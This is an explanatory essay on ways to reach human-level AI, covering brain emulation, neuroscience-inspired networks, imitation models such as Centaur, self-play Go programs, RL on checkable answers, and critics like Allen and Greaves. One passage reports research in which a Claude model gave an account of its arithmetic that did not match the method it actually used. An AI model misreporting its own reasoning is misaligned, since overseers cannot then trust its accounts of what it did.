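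Sandberg and Bostrom argue that people could do all this without understanding how the brain produces intelligence. They would need a complete inventory of its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours, and the intelligence would follow. But whole brain emulation is feasible only if details below some level don't matter. Computers have such a level, so a program can emulate an old games console by tracking its bits without simulating the electrons in its circuits. Most workshop participants guessed that the right level for the brain lay between networks of firing neurons and the chemistry inside each cell. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved.

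### How much anyone has mapped

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. The largest maps at the level of single synapses cover far fewer:

| Tissue | Neurons | The human brain has |
|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 302 | 285 million times as many |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 139,255 | 618,000 times as many |
| Mouse, a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | about 120,000 | 717,000 times as many |
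| Human, about a cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | about 16,000 | 5.4 million times as many |

The FlyWire Consortium published the fly map in 2024. The mouse map, published in 2025, includes 523 million synapses that software detected, but people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. They have fully proofread 104 neurons in the human sample.

The worm map dates from 1986, so the largest complete map grew about 460-fold in 38 years, doubling roughly every four years and four months. At that pace, researchers would map a whole human brain in the early 2100s. A trend based on two maps is unreliable, though, and costs have been falling. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm map and roughly $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping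 a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by one of the report's co-authors, is much more hopeful. It cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. The essay argues that mapping one might now take only five years and $100 million, or less than $1.50 a neuron. One reason is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve it. Another is Google's PATHFINDER software, which can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that speed, a mouse brain would take some 6.5 million hours, or five years with about 150 copies running continuously. That is feasible, but nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain this way.

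Computers can already run models much larger than these maps. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a mouse cortex simulation with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But the team built it from databases of cell types and connections, not a scan of one mouse's cortex, so it doesn't emulate any particular mouse.

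The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human brain emulation is probably a few decades away. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, so the field's pace so far may reflect a lack of money and staff as much as the difficulty of the problem.

### Why a wiring diagram is not enough

Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans* for forty years, but nobody has yet turned it into a program that does everything the worm does.

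A wiring diagram does not show what each connection does. Suppose a worm's diagram shows neuron A making ten synapses onto a neuron that controls a muscle, and neuron B making five. If A excites the target and B inhibits it, their combined signal is +5 and the muscle contracts. With the same diagram, if A inhibits the target and B excites it, the signal is −5 and the muscle relaxes.

Worm neurons also affect one another without synapses, by releasing molecules called neuropeptides that drift to other cells. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate individual neurons while recording the responses of others, and measured 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, and the team traced part of the difference to signalling outside synapses by testing mutant worms. As many as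 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, and nobody knows how much that matters.

Some models do better because they use recordings of neural activity as well as anatomy. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 of the worm's neurons, crawls in a realistic zigzag towards an attractive chemical. Its builders adjusted its connections until the simulated activity resembled recordings from real worms. Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms. Emulating the worm may still be possible, but it would require many more measurements than researchers have now.

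A wiring diagram can still predict a good deal. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains a model of the fruit fly's brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They took the connections and synapse counts from the wiring diagram, used software to predict whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and gave every neuron the same threshold. When they stimulated the simulated sugar sensors, activity spread to MN9, a neuron that makes a real fly extend its proboscis to feed. They then activated the same neurons in living flies, which confirmed some of the model's predictions but not others.

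In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual fly body and announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, explains what the program does:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads a few neurons that Eon picked by hand and turns their activity into a command such as "walk forward" or "groom".
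4. A controller that already knows how to walk or groom moves the body, and the cycle repeats.

In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. According to the essay, a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Eon was more modest in its technical account than in its announcement, and conceded that it had chosen some of the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily. The demonstration is useful engineering but very weak evidence that anyone can emulate a fly.

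One reader of the essay argued that rough emulations might work better in larger brains. Each neuron in a worm has its own function, but among 100,000 neurons many are more or less interchangeable, and artificial networks keep working after engineers delete some of their connections or add noise. Another reader replied that this holds only for errors that are independent of one another. If 10,000 equal synapses are each wrong by about 10 per cent at random, their combined signal is typically wrong by only 0.1 per cent, but if the model makes them all 10 per cent too strong, the signal is wrong by 10 per cent. Overlooking a chemical would cause this kind of shared error, which could be large, since even a tiny dose of LSD has a strong effect on the brain.

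### Programs built from spoken reasoning

Researchers were trying to copy the principles of human thinking long before anyone had mapped a connectome. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which they meant as a theory of human thinking as well as a useful program. Newell and Simon asked people to talk aloud while solving logic exercises, then compared what the people said with the program's steps.

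The program's main technique, means-ends analysis, compares the present situation with the goal and looks for an action that reduces the difference. Its developers gave the example of a parent who wants to get a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, and a car reduces distance. The car won't start because its battery is dead, so getting a battery becomes a new goal, and the same procedure applies to it.

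This worked on logic exercises and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. But someone had to supply the possible differences and actions for every new kind of problem, because the program couldn't detect for itself that, for example, a car wouldn't start.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Society of Mind* (1986) that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Chess players can explain their plans, but recognising a face or keeping one's balance happens without conscious attention, so nobody can explain how they do it. Researchers who build a program from what people say about their reasoning will therefore miss most of what the mind does.

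Moravec made a related observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* (1988). Computers could easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but engineers struggled to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He explained that natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and seems hard mainly because people are not very good at it.

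If Moravec was right, most of what evolution achieved lies in abilities that people cannot describe, so engineers have to reproduce them by examining brains or by training machines on examples. However, nobody has tested his rule on a fair sample of tasks, and researchers naturally pay most attention to the cases where people and machines differ. Tasks that are hard for machines also don't always stay hard. Programmers failed for decades to make computers recognise objects in photographs, and then it became routine within a few years.

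### Ideas from neuroscience

Computer vision provides the best example of engineers taking a principle from the brain. Around 1960, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, and others that tolerate small shifts in its position. Kunihiko Fukushima built a layered network modelled on these two kinds of cell in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a similar network to read handwritten postcodes.

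These networks rely on convolution, which applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. If an image has 100 by 100 pixels and the next layer has as many units, connecting every pixel to every unit takes 100 million weights. A convolutional filter covering 3 by 3 pixels needs only nine, because it uses the same nine everywhere. Convolution departs from biology in this respect, because neurons in different parts of the cortex have no known way of sharing their synaptic strengths.

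The link between replay in the brain and replay in AI is less direct. In 1994, Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that sleeping rats repeat some of the patterns of brain activity they had while running through a maze. DeepMind's Atari-playing program of 2013 stored its past experiences and trained on random samples of them, so that it learned more from each one. But Long-Ji Lin had already published this technique in 1992, for engineering reasons, so he could not have taken it from the rat study.

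With reward prediction, the debt runs mostly the other way. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed learning rules for machines that drew on psychologists' theories of how animals learn. The central quantity is a prediction error:

error = reward now + reward still expected − reward expected before

Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice worth 1. At first it expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. Once it has learned that juice follows the light, the light produces the +1 error, because it raises the expected reward from 0 to 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the juice doesn't arrive, the error is −1. Wolfram Schultz had recorded this pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys, and in 1997 he, Peter Dayan and Read Montague explained the recordings with the machine-learning rule.

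Researchers who want more of this exchange call their programme NeuroAI. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Anthony Zador and colleagues argued that AI lacks abilities that even simple animals have, and proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave like a real member of its species. Their argument builds on Moravec's paradox. If movement and perception took evolution the longest, engineers may have the most to learn from neuroscience about those abilities. Other projects are gathering data on a large scale. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and mentions doubts about whether it is feasible or useful.

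### Which methods lead beyond the human level

Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by reproducing more skilfully. Emulation isn't extendible either, because a better scan of an engineer's brain makes the copy more faithful but no more intelligent than the engineer.

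An emulation can still run faster than the original. Suppose a company emulates a chip designer at 100 times human speed, and her next chip needs ten years of thought plus two years of waiting for a factory to make and test prototypes. The designer herself would take 12 years. The emulation would finish the thinking in 0.1 years but still wait two years for the factory, so the project would take 2.1 years and go less than six times as fast. A project in pure mathematics would go 100 times as fast. The company could also run a thousand copies of her on a thousand projects, but each copy would be exactly as intelligent as she is.

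All this thinking would take a great deal of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If emulating a human at normal speed takes 10¹⁹ operations per second, that much compute would run one emulation for about 19 months. At 100 times normal speed, it would last less than six days and produce the same 19 months of thought. If 10¹⁵ operations per second were enough for normal speed, the same compute would last about 16,000 years. A faithful emulation probably needs more than 10¹⁵, since it has to calculate details of cells that may contribute little to thinking.

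Emulation could lead indirectly to AI that surpasses the human level. Chalmers suggests that fast emulations might do the research that produces a more intelligent system, or that people might learn to modify the emulations. Experimenters could enlarge one region of an emulated brain, alter the chemistry of another, test a thousand variants and keep the best. This would again be Turing's trial and error, from a very good starting point but with little idea of which changes are worth trying.

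A designer who knows the principles behind a system can change it on purpose. AlexNet, a convolutional network with eight layers, won the main image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of about 15 per cent. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the network's five best guesses. The 2015 winner, from Microsoft, had 152 layers and an error rate below 4 per cent. One person who tried the test had an error rate of about 5 per cent. The engineers could extend the method because they knew what a layer was for, and they added shortcut connections that let such deep networks learn. The gain was on one narrow task, so it isn't evidence that people can extend every principle of human thought as easily.

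### How much recent AI progress came from copying brains

None of today's leading AI systems runs an emulated brain, and none came from Newell and Simon's method, which is still used in planning software and in psychologists' models of thinking. Neuroscience contributed more, though mostly long ago. It supplied the artificial neuron in the 1940s and the layered design behind convolution, and the field would probably look very different without them.

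AI has borrowed much less from brain research since about 2017. That year, Google engineers working on machine translation introduced the transformer, the network design behind most language models. They didn't derive its "attention" mechanism from studies of attention in the brain. Neuroscientists also haven't found anything in the brain that clearly does what backpropagation does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI architectures fundamentally different from brains despite the similar terminology.

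Similarity between a network and the brain is a poor measure of how much engineers copied. Networks trained on photographs learn edge detectors much like those that Hubel and Wiesel found, although nobody programs them in. Both natural selection and gradient descent produced edge detectors because detecting edges is useful. Nobody has measured what share of AI progress came from neuroscience, but the gains of the past few years have come mainly from more compute, better training methods and enormous collections of what people have written and done.

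## Learning from human behaviour and going beyond it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that the human writer used and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln(probability assigned to the writer's token)

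The penalty is 0.11 if the network assigned the actual next token a probability of 90 per cent, and 2.3 if it assigned 10 per cent. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty over trillions of tokens. To write something new, the program picks a token at random according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

Engineers don't need a theory of cognition to train a network on human behaviour. Some texts contain the line "17 × 24 = 408", and a network that can multiply will predict the end of it better than one that can't. Training therefore favors any weights that can multiply, whether or not people multiply that way. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model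 how it got 95, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, an explanation it had learned from people that didn't match the method it had used.

A network can learn skills that people can't put into words, such as telling which sentences sound natural, as long as those skills leave traces in text. Physical skills leave few, so a network needs other kinds of recordings to learn them.

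### Centaur

Psychologists have also trained a model to imitate people's choices in experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, which they made by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts, collectively called Psych-101, contain about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and the transcript lists every choice and what it paid. The team kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained additional ones, 0.15 per cent as many, counting only errors in predicting what a participant did. This took about five days on one graphics processor. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that they had essentially taught the model to mimic the participants.

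Binz and colleagues then tested it on people and experiments that it had not trained on. They compared it with plain Llama and with specialised models, which are formulas that psychologists have devised for particular kinds of task. These are the average penalties, so lower is better:

| Test | Centaur | Plain Llama | Specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
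| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A game with three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, a subject left out of the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A penalty of 0.44 corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for 0.56. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. In the task with three slot machines, the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would give a penalty of 1.10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of values to everybody.

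Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two slot machines whose payouts swap halfway through the game. People stay with the better machine, notice after a few turns that it has stopped paying, and switch. A program that always predicts "the same as last time" will predict nearly all their choices correctly, but it will never switch if it plays the game itself. When Centaur played by itself, with its own choices fed back to it, it switched only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all. Plain Llama was worse at predicting choices in this game but better at playing it.

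The two teams got different results on another slot-machine game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing by itself, earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that a longer game didn't change Centaur's choices the way it changes people's. The teams used different measures, so both results could be right.

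Any system that learns by imitation can compound its own mistakes. Its training data contains the situations that people get into, so a mistake that people rarely make puts it in an unfamiliar situation, where another mistake is more likely. Even if mistakes were independent, a system with a 1 per cent chance of error at each step would have only a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without an error.

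Liu and Ding (2025) suspected in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* that Centaur relies on statistical cues instead of understanding the task. They took four tasks on which it does especially well and deleted the instructions. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four. It also beat them when the instructions said to answer "J" every time, although a model following those instructions would have answered only "J". With everything deleted except the participant's string of choices, it still beat them on two tasks. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, Ding compares Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers.

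These results show that a person's earlier choices reveal a lot about the next one, but they are weaker evidence that Centaur ignores the task. Liu and Ding acknowledge that its predictions were significantly worse without the real instructions. And if the transcript shows someone disobeying the order to press J, a good model should predict more disobedience.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of memory has to rule something out, such as memories that get easier to recall as time passes, but that Centaur could fit data showing this just as well. The Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.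 In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) described one of the tasks to other language models, without training them on it, and found that they fit human choices about as well as Centaur did. They also found that models without the special training could match human brain activity about as well, which weakens the suggestion that Centaur had become more brain-like.

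These objections are serious for psychology but matter less to engineers, who can use a machine that does a task well without knowing whether it does it as people do. But the objections make it less likely that engineers will learn the principles of human thought from a good imitator, so this kind of imitation may not by itself give them what Chalmers calls an extendible method.

### Averaging out mistakes

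Imitation learning trains a network to match people, including their mistakes. If three in ten chess players at some level fall into a certain trap, the network with the lowest training penalty also falls into it three times in ten. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that an ideal imitator can't do better on average than the best of the people it learned from, provided that each of them is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any situation. Its performance is then an average of theirs.

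A program that imitates human players can outperform them if it changes how it picks its moves. Suppose a position has one good move and six bad ones, and players choose the good move 40 per cent of the time and each bad one 10 per cent of the time. An imitator that picks moves in those proportions is no better than the players, but one that always picks the most probable move is right every time. A setting called the temperature allows for behaviour between these two. Usually, the program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the good move gets 0.4² = 0.16 and the six bad ones get 0.1² = 0.01 each, so the program picks the good move 0.16/0.22, or 73 per cent, of the time.

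Low temperature works like a majority vote, and it can also combine different people's expertise. For example, a doctor and a lawyer might answer questions that each have ten possible answers. Each is always right in their own field and guesses at random in the other. A network that imitates both equally gives the right answer a probability of 55 per cent (the average of 100 and 10) and each wrong answer 5 per cent. If it always picks the most probable answer, it is right in both fields and so outperforms both people.

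To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on chess games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The networks saw the moves and the result of each game but never the board or the rules. At a temperature close to zero, they played as follows:

| Highest rating in the training games | The network's rating |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
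| 1500 | no clear improvement on 1500 |

A player with a 500-point lead should score about 95 per cent against the weaker player. Most of the gain came from a few positions in each game, where the network avoided a blunder that a weak player might have made. Zhang and colleagues think the network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 failed to improve because stronger players' moves vary less. The opening and endgame positions they could measure fitted this explanation.

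Voting removes only the mistakes that people make in different ways. If 60 per cent of players fall into a trap, lowering the temperature makes the network fall into it every time. The gain is also hard to repeat, because a network that nearly always plays its most probable move produces games with very little disagreement for a successor to average out. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

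### Search and self-play

Go programs did find moves that no expert had taught them. In 2016 AlphaGo, built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind had first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a reward, in this case winning. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2017, used no human games. It started with random weights and the rules of Go, and repeated a cycle:

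1. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search program uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations, and so usually finds a better move than the network's own first choice.
2. The program plays both sides to the end of the game, and the rules determine the winner.
3. Training shifts the weights so that the network's suggestions come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
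4. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves again.

The network still learns by imitation, but it imitates a player stronger than itself, and that player improves whenever the network does. Search greatly strengthened the final version of AlphaGo Zero, which had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours despite being worse at predicting human moves, which suggests that past a certain point, predicting human moves more accurately no longer meant playing better Go.

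Here, improvements did lead to further improvements, although AlphaGo Zero's rating climbed steeply at first and then much more slowly. People had written the search and the training procedure, and these stayed the same throughout, so the system did not redesign itself.

Self-play can also leave blind spots, because the program trains only against opponents that play as it does. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a program trained much like AlphaGo Zero. He slowly encircled its stones, a strategy that other researchers had found with a computer and that a human opponent would probably have noticed.

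Go suits this method unusually well. Its rules are exact, so the program can play millions of simulated games, and each game ends with a definite winner. A company can't run a new product launch 4.9 million times to see what works. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go, because a computer can often check an answer.

### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards applies this idea to language models. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the successful solutions more likely. For coding problems, the reward depends on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so in principle it could discover methods that no person has used.

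Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether this happens. They compared models before and after such training with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Before training, a model might solve problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After training, it might solve A in 90 per cent and never solve B.

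| | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

Given 256 attempts, the model could solve both problems before training but only one of them afterwards. Training looks like a great success if the model is given only one attempt.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in many tests. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. They concluded that the training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new ones.

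A model with hundreds of attempts might hit on the right number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved in a set of school-level questions. The original model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of the 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. The original models also caught up on computer code, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

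*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) also supports this conclusion. A better way of sampling answers from a base model, which uses more computation per answer but no further training, nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kinds of problem used in training and sometimes beat it on other kinds. If better sampling achieves almost as much as reinforcement learning, most of the ability must already have been in the base model.

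A team at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*, a May 2025 paper. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and focused too much on mathematics, where base models have already seen many examples. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. These gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

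*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that long training raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average scores by 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 per cent in programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. These gains can't settle the dispute, because finding old solutions more reliably would also raise average scores. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if it follows a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. The sequence might matter because a model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost certainly earn no reward in sixteen attempts, and so learn nothing. Practice on easier problems can raise its chances until it sometimes solves the hard one and can learn from it.

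The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success at each step to 95 per cent, it will complete the task 36 per cent of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now do a task that it could not do in practice before. Yue and colleagues recognise a related problem with pass@k, which is that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Their evidence is strong for short problems and the amount of training they examined, but much weaker for tasks with hundreds of steps.

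They also found that training a model on a stronger model's answers clearly did extend what the weaker model could solve. That suggests a way to repeat AlphaGo Zero's cycle with language. Reinforcement learning or search would produce better answers than the model usually gives, and a new model trained on them would start from a higher level. How far this can go depends on whether the checks remain reliable as the problems get harder.

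### Does human knowledge hold machines back?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers rely too much on human knowledge. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have ultimately been the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the amount available were fixed, which makes building in human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. A little later, much more computation is available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes their system.

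One of Sutton's examples is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. But Deep Blue also relied on human knowledge, scoring positions with thousands of features that its engineers had worked out by hand with grandmasters' help. Go is a better example because AlphaGo Zero used no human strategy. Centaur also fits the lesson, since a general network with enough data predicted people's choices better than formulas that psychologists had spent decades refining.

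In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton extended the argument from knowledge built in by hand to data produced by people. *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), an introduction to a talk by Sutton from the Canadian research institute Amii, describes the change they expect as a move from learning only from human data to learning from a system's own interactions and observations. Silver and Sutton argue that the most useful human data is running out, and that a system that copies human reasoning will also copy its errors. A system that had learned from the thinkers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. To get past such beliefs, it would have to make predictions, act and observe the results.

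AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, proves mathematical theorems in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated some 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

AlphaProof also illustrates the main reply to them, which is that the strongest general systems still begin with human data. The models that Yue and colleagues studied had all learned from enormous amounts of human text before reinforcement learning started. Two players who make random moves in Go will still finish the game with a winner, so even a random network gets useful feedback from its first game. But a network that writes random tokens will essentially never produce a valid proof or a working program, so it would earn almost no reward. Training on human text first makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed.

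It is less clear whether starting from human data lowers the level a system eventually reaches. AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program, started from human games and then improved through self-play. Its rating was 4,858, below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, and it lost their match by 11 games to 89. Master also used hand-designed features, which may explain some of the difference. But Master had beaten the world's leading professionals in 60 online games without a loss, so starting from human games did not keep it at the human level. The Bitter Lesson is therefore better supported as an argument against methods that keep a system tied to human ideas than as a reason to avoid human data at the start.

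Outside games and mathematics, checking an idea often means testing it against nature or other people, which is slow. In psychology, for example, a theory of how people choose is right only if people choose that way. Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain people's choices in an experiment where they compared two products using expert ratings. Its explanation was that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This fitted the choices better than any of the three strategies that the original researchers had considered, with a score of 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted well, saw that people sometimes follow a reliable expert even against the majority, and replaced the strict rule with a weighted mixture. That brought the score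 to 71.7, a larger improvement than DeepSeek-R1's rule had made over the earlier strategies.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of this work. AI agents developed theories of choice from fifty experiments in which Centaur replaced the participants, with 25 simulated people in each. The run took roughly 24 hours on a single processor, far less time than recruiting and testing that many volunteers would take. The researchers then tested the theories in ten experiments with real people and concluded that theories from simulated data can generalize to humans. The human experiments were still necessary because a theory can fit Centaur perfectly and reproduce its mistakes.

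## Objections from the complexity of cognition

The methods described so far work only if cognition is simple enough for someone to copy or for a network to learn. Several critics think it isn't. Some conclude that machines will never match people, while others expect them to do so eventually, but much later than enthusiasts predict. Still others argue only that one way of imitating people can't work, which would leave engineers free to try another.

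### The complexity brake

The best-known case for a long delay is *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. It responds to Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence and transform the world by 2045. He based this forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he says that the speed and cost-effectiveness of chips improve exponentially, and that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing. He estimated that there would be about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, measured at the rate of his day.

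Faster chips don't supply the software, however. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, lists the three ways of getting it that Allen and Greaves considered:

- Scientists reach a detailed understanding of the brain.
- Engineers duplicate a brain.
- Engineers build something equivalent from scratch.

In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves thought AI was unlikely to reach human-level intelligence by 2045, whether by understanding the brain, duplicating it, or writing programs from scratch. They argued that brain science had barely begun to explain cognition, and that its big discoveries came at irregular intervals rather than on an exponential curve. Duplicating a brain would also require this understanding, because even a good scan doesn't show how the parts behave. They described the AI programs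 of the time as brittle and unable to generalize beyond the narrow tasks they were written for.

The complexity brake is an argument that progress will stay slow. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance reveals a harder problem. Suppose the first level of understanding takes five years and each further level takes twice as much research as the one before. With a constant research effort, four levels take 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 = 75 years. But if better instruments and more scientists double the research done per year from each level to the next, every level takes five years and progress does not slow.

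The argument holds only if difficulty grows faster than the ability to deal with it, and Allen and Greaves measured neither. AI Impacts similarly objects that slow progress and a long way to go aren't enough to determine whether the goal will be reached by a particular date.

Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that human-level AI will take a long time to reach. Allen and Greaves thought a singularity might one day occur, but only after a very long time.

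### Kurzweil's reply from the genome

Allen and Greaves had suggested that evolution refined every circuit in the brain individually. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered that this is impossible, because the brain's design comes from the genome and the genome is too small to describe every circuit separately. He had been making this calculation for years:

1. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits.
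2. At eight bits to a byte, that is 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million.
3. Many sequences repeat, so compression can shrink the genome to about 50 million bytes.
4. If half of that concerns the brain, the brain's design takes about 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of computer code.

Kurzweil's compressed figure varies between essays. *One Half an Argument*, written for the website Edge, gives 23 million bytes, and *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* gives 30 to 100 million. In *The Intelligent Universe*, also on Edge, he puts the information in a finished brain at thousands of trillions of bytes, so by any of these figures the design would be millions of times smaller than the brain itself.

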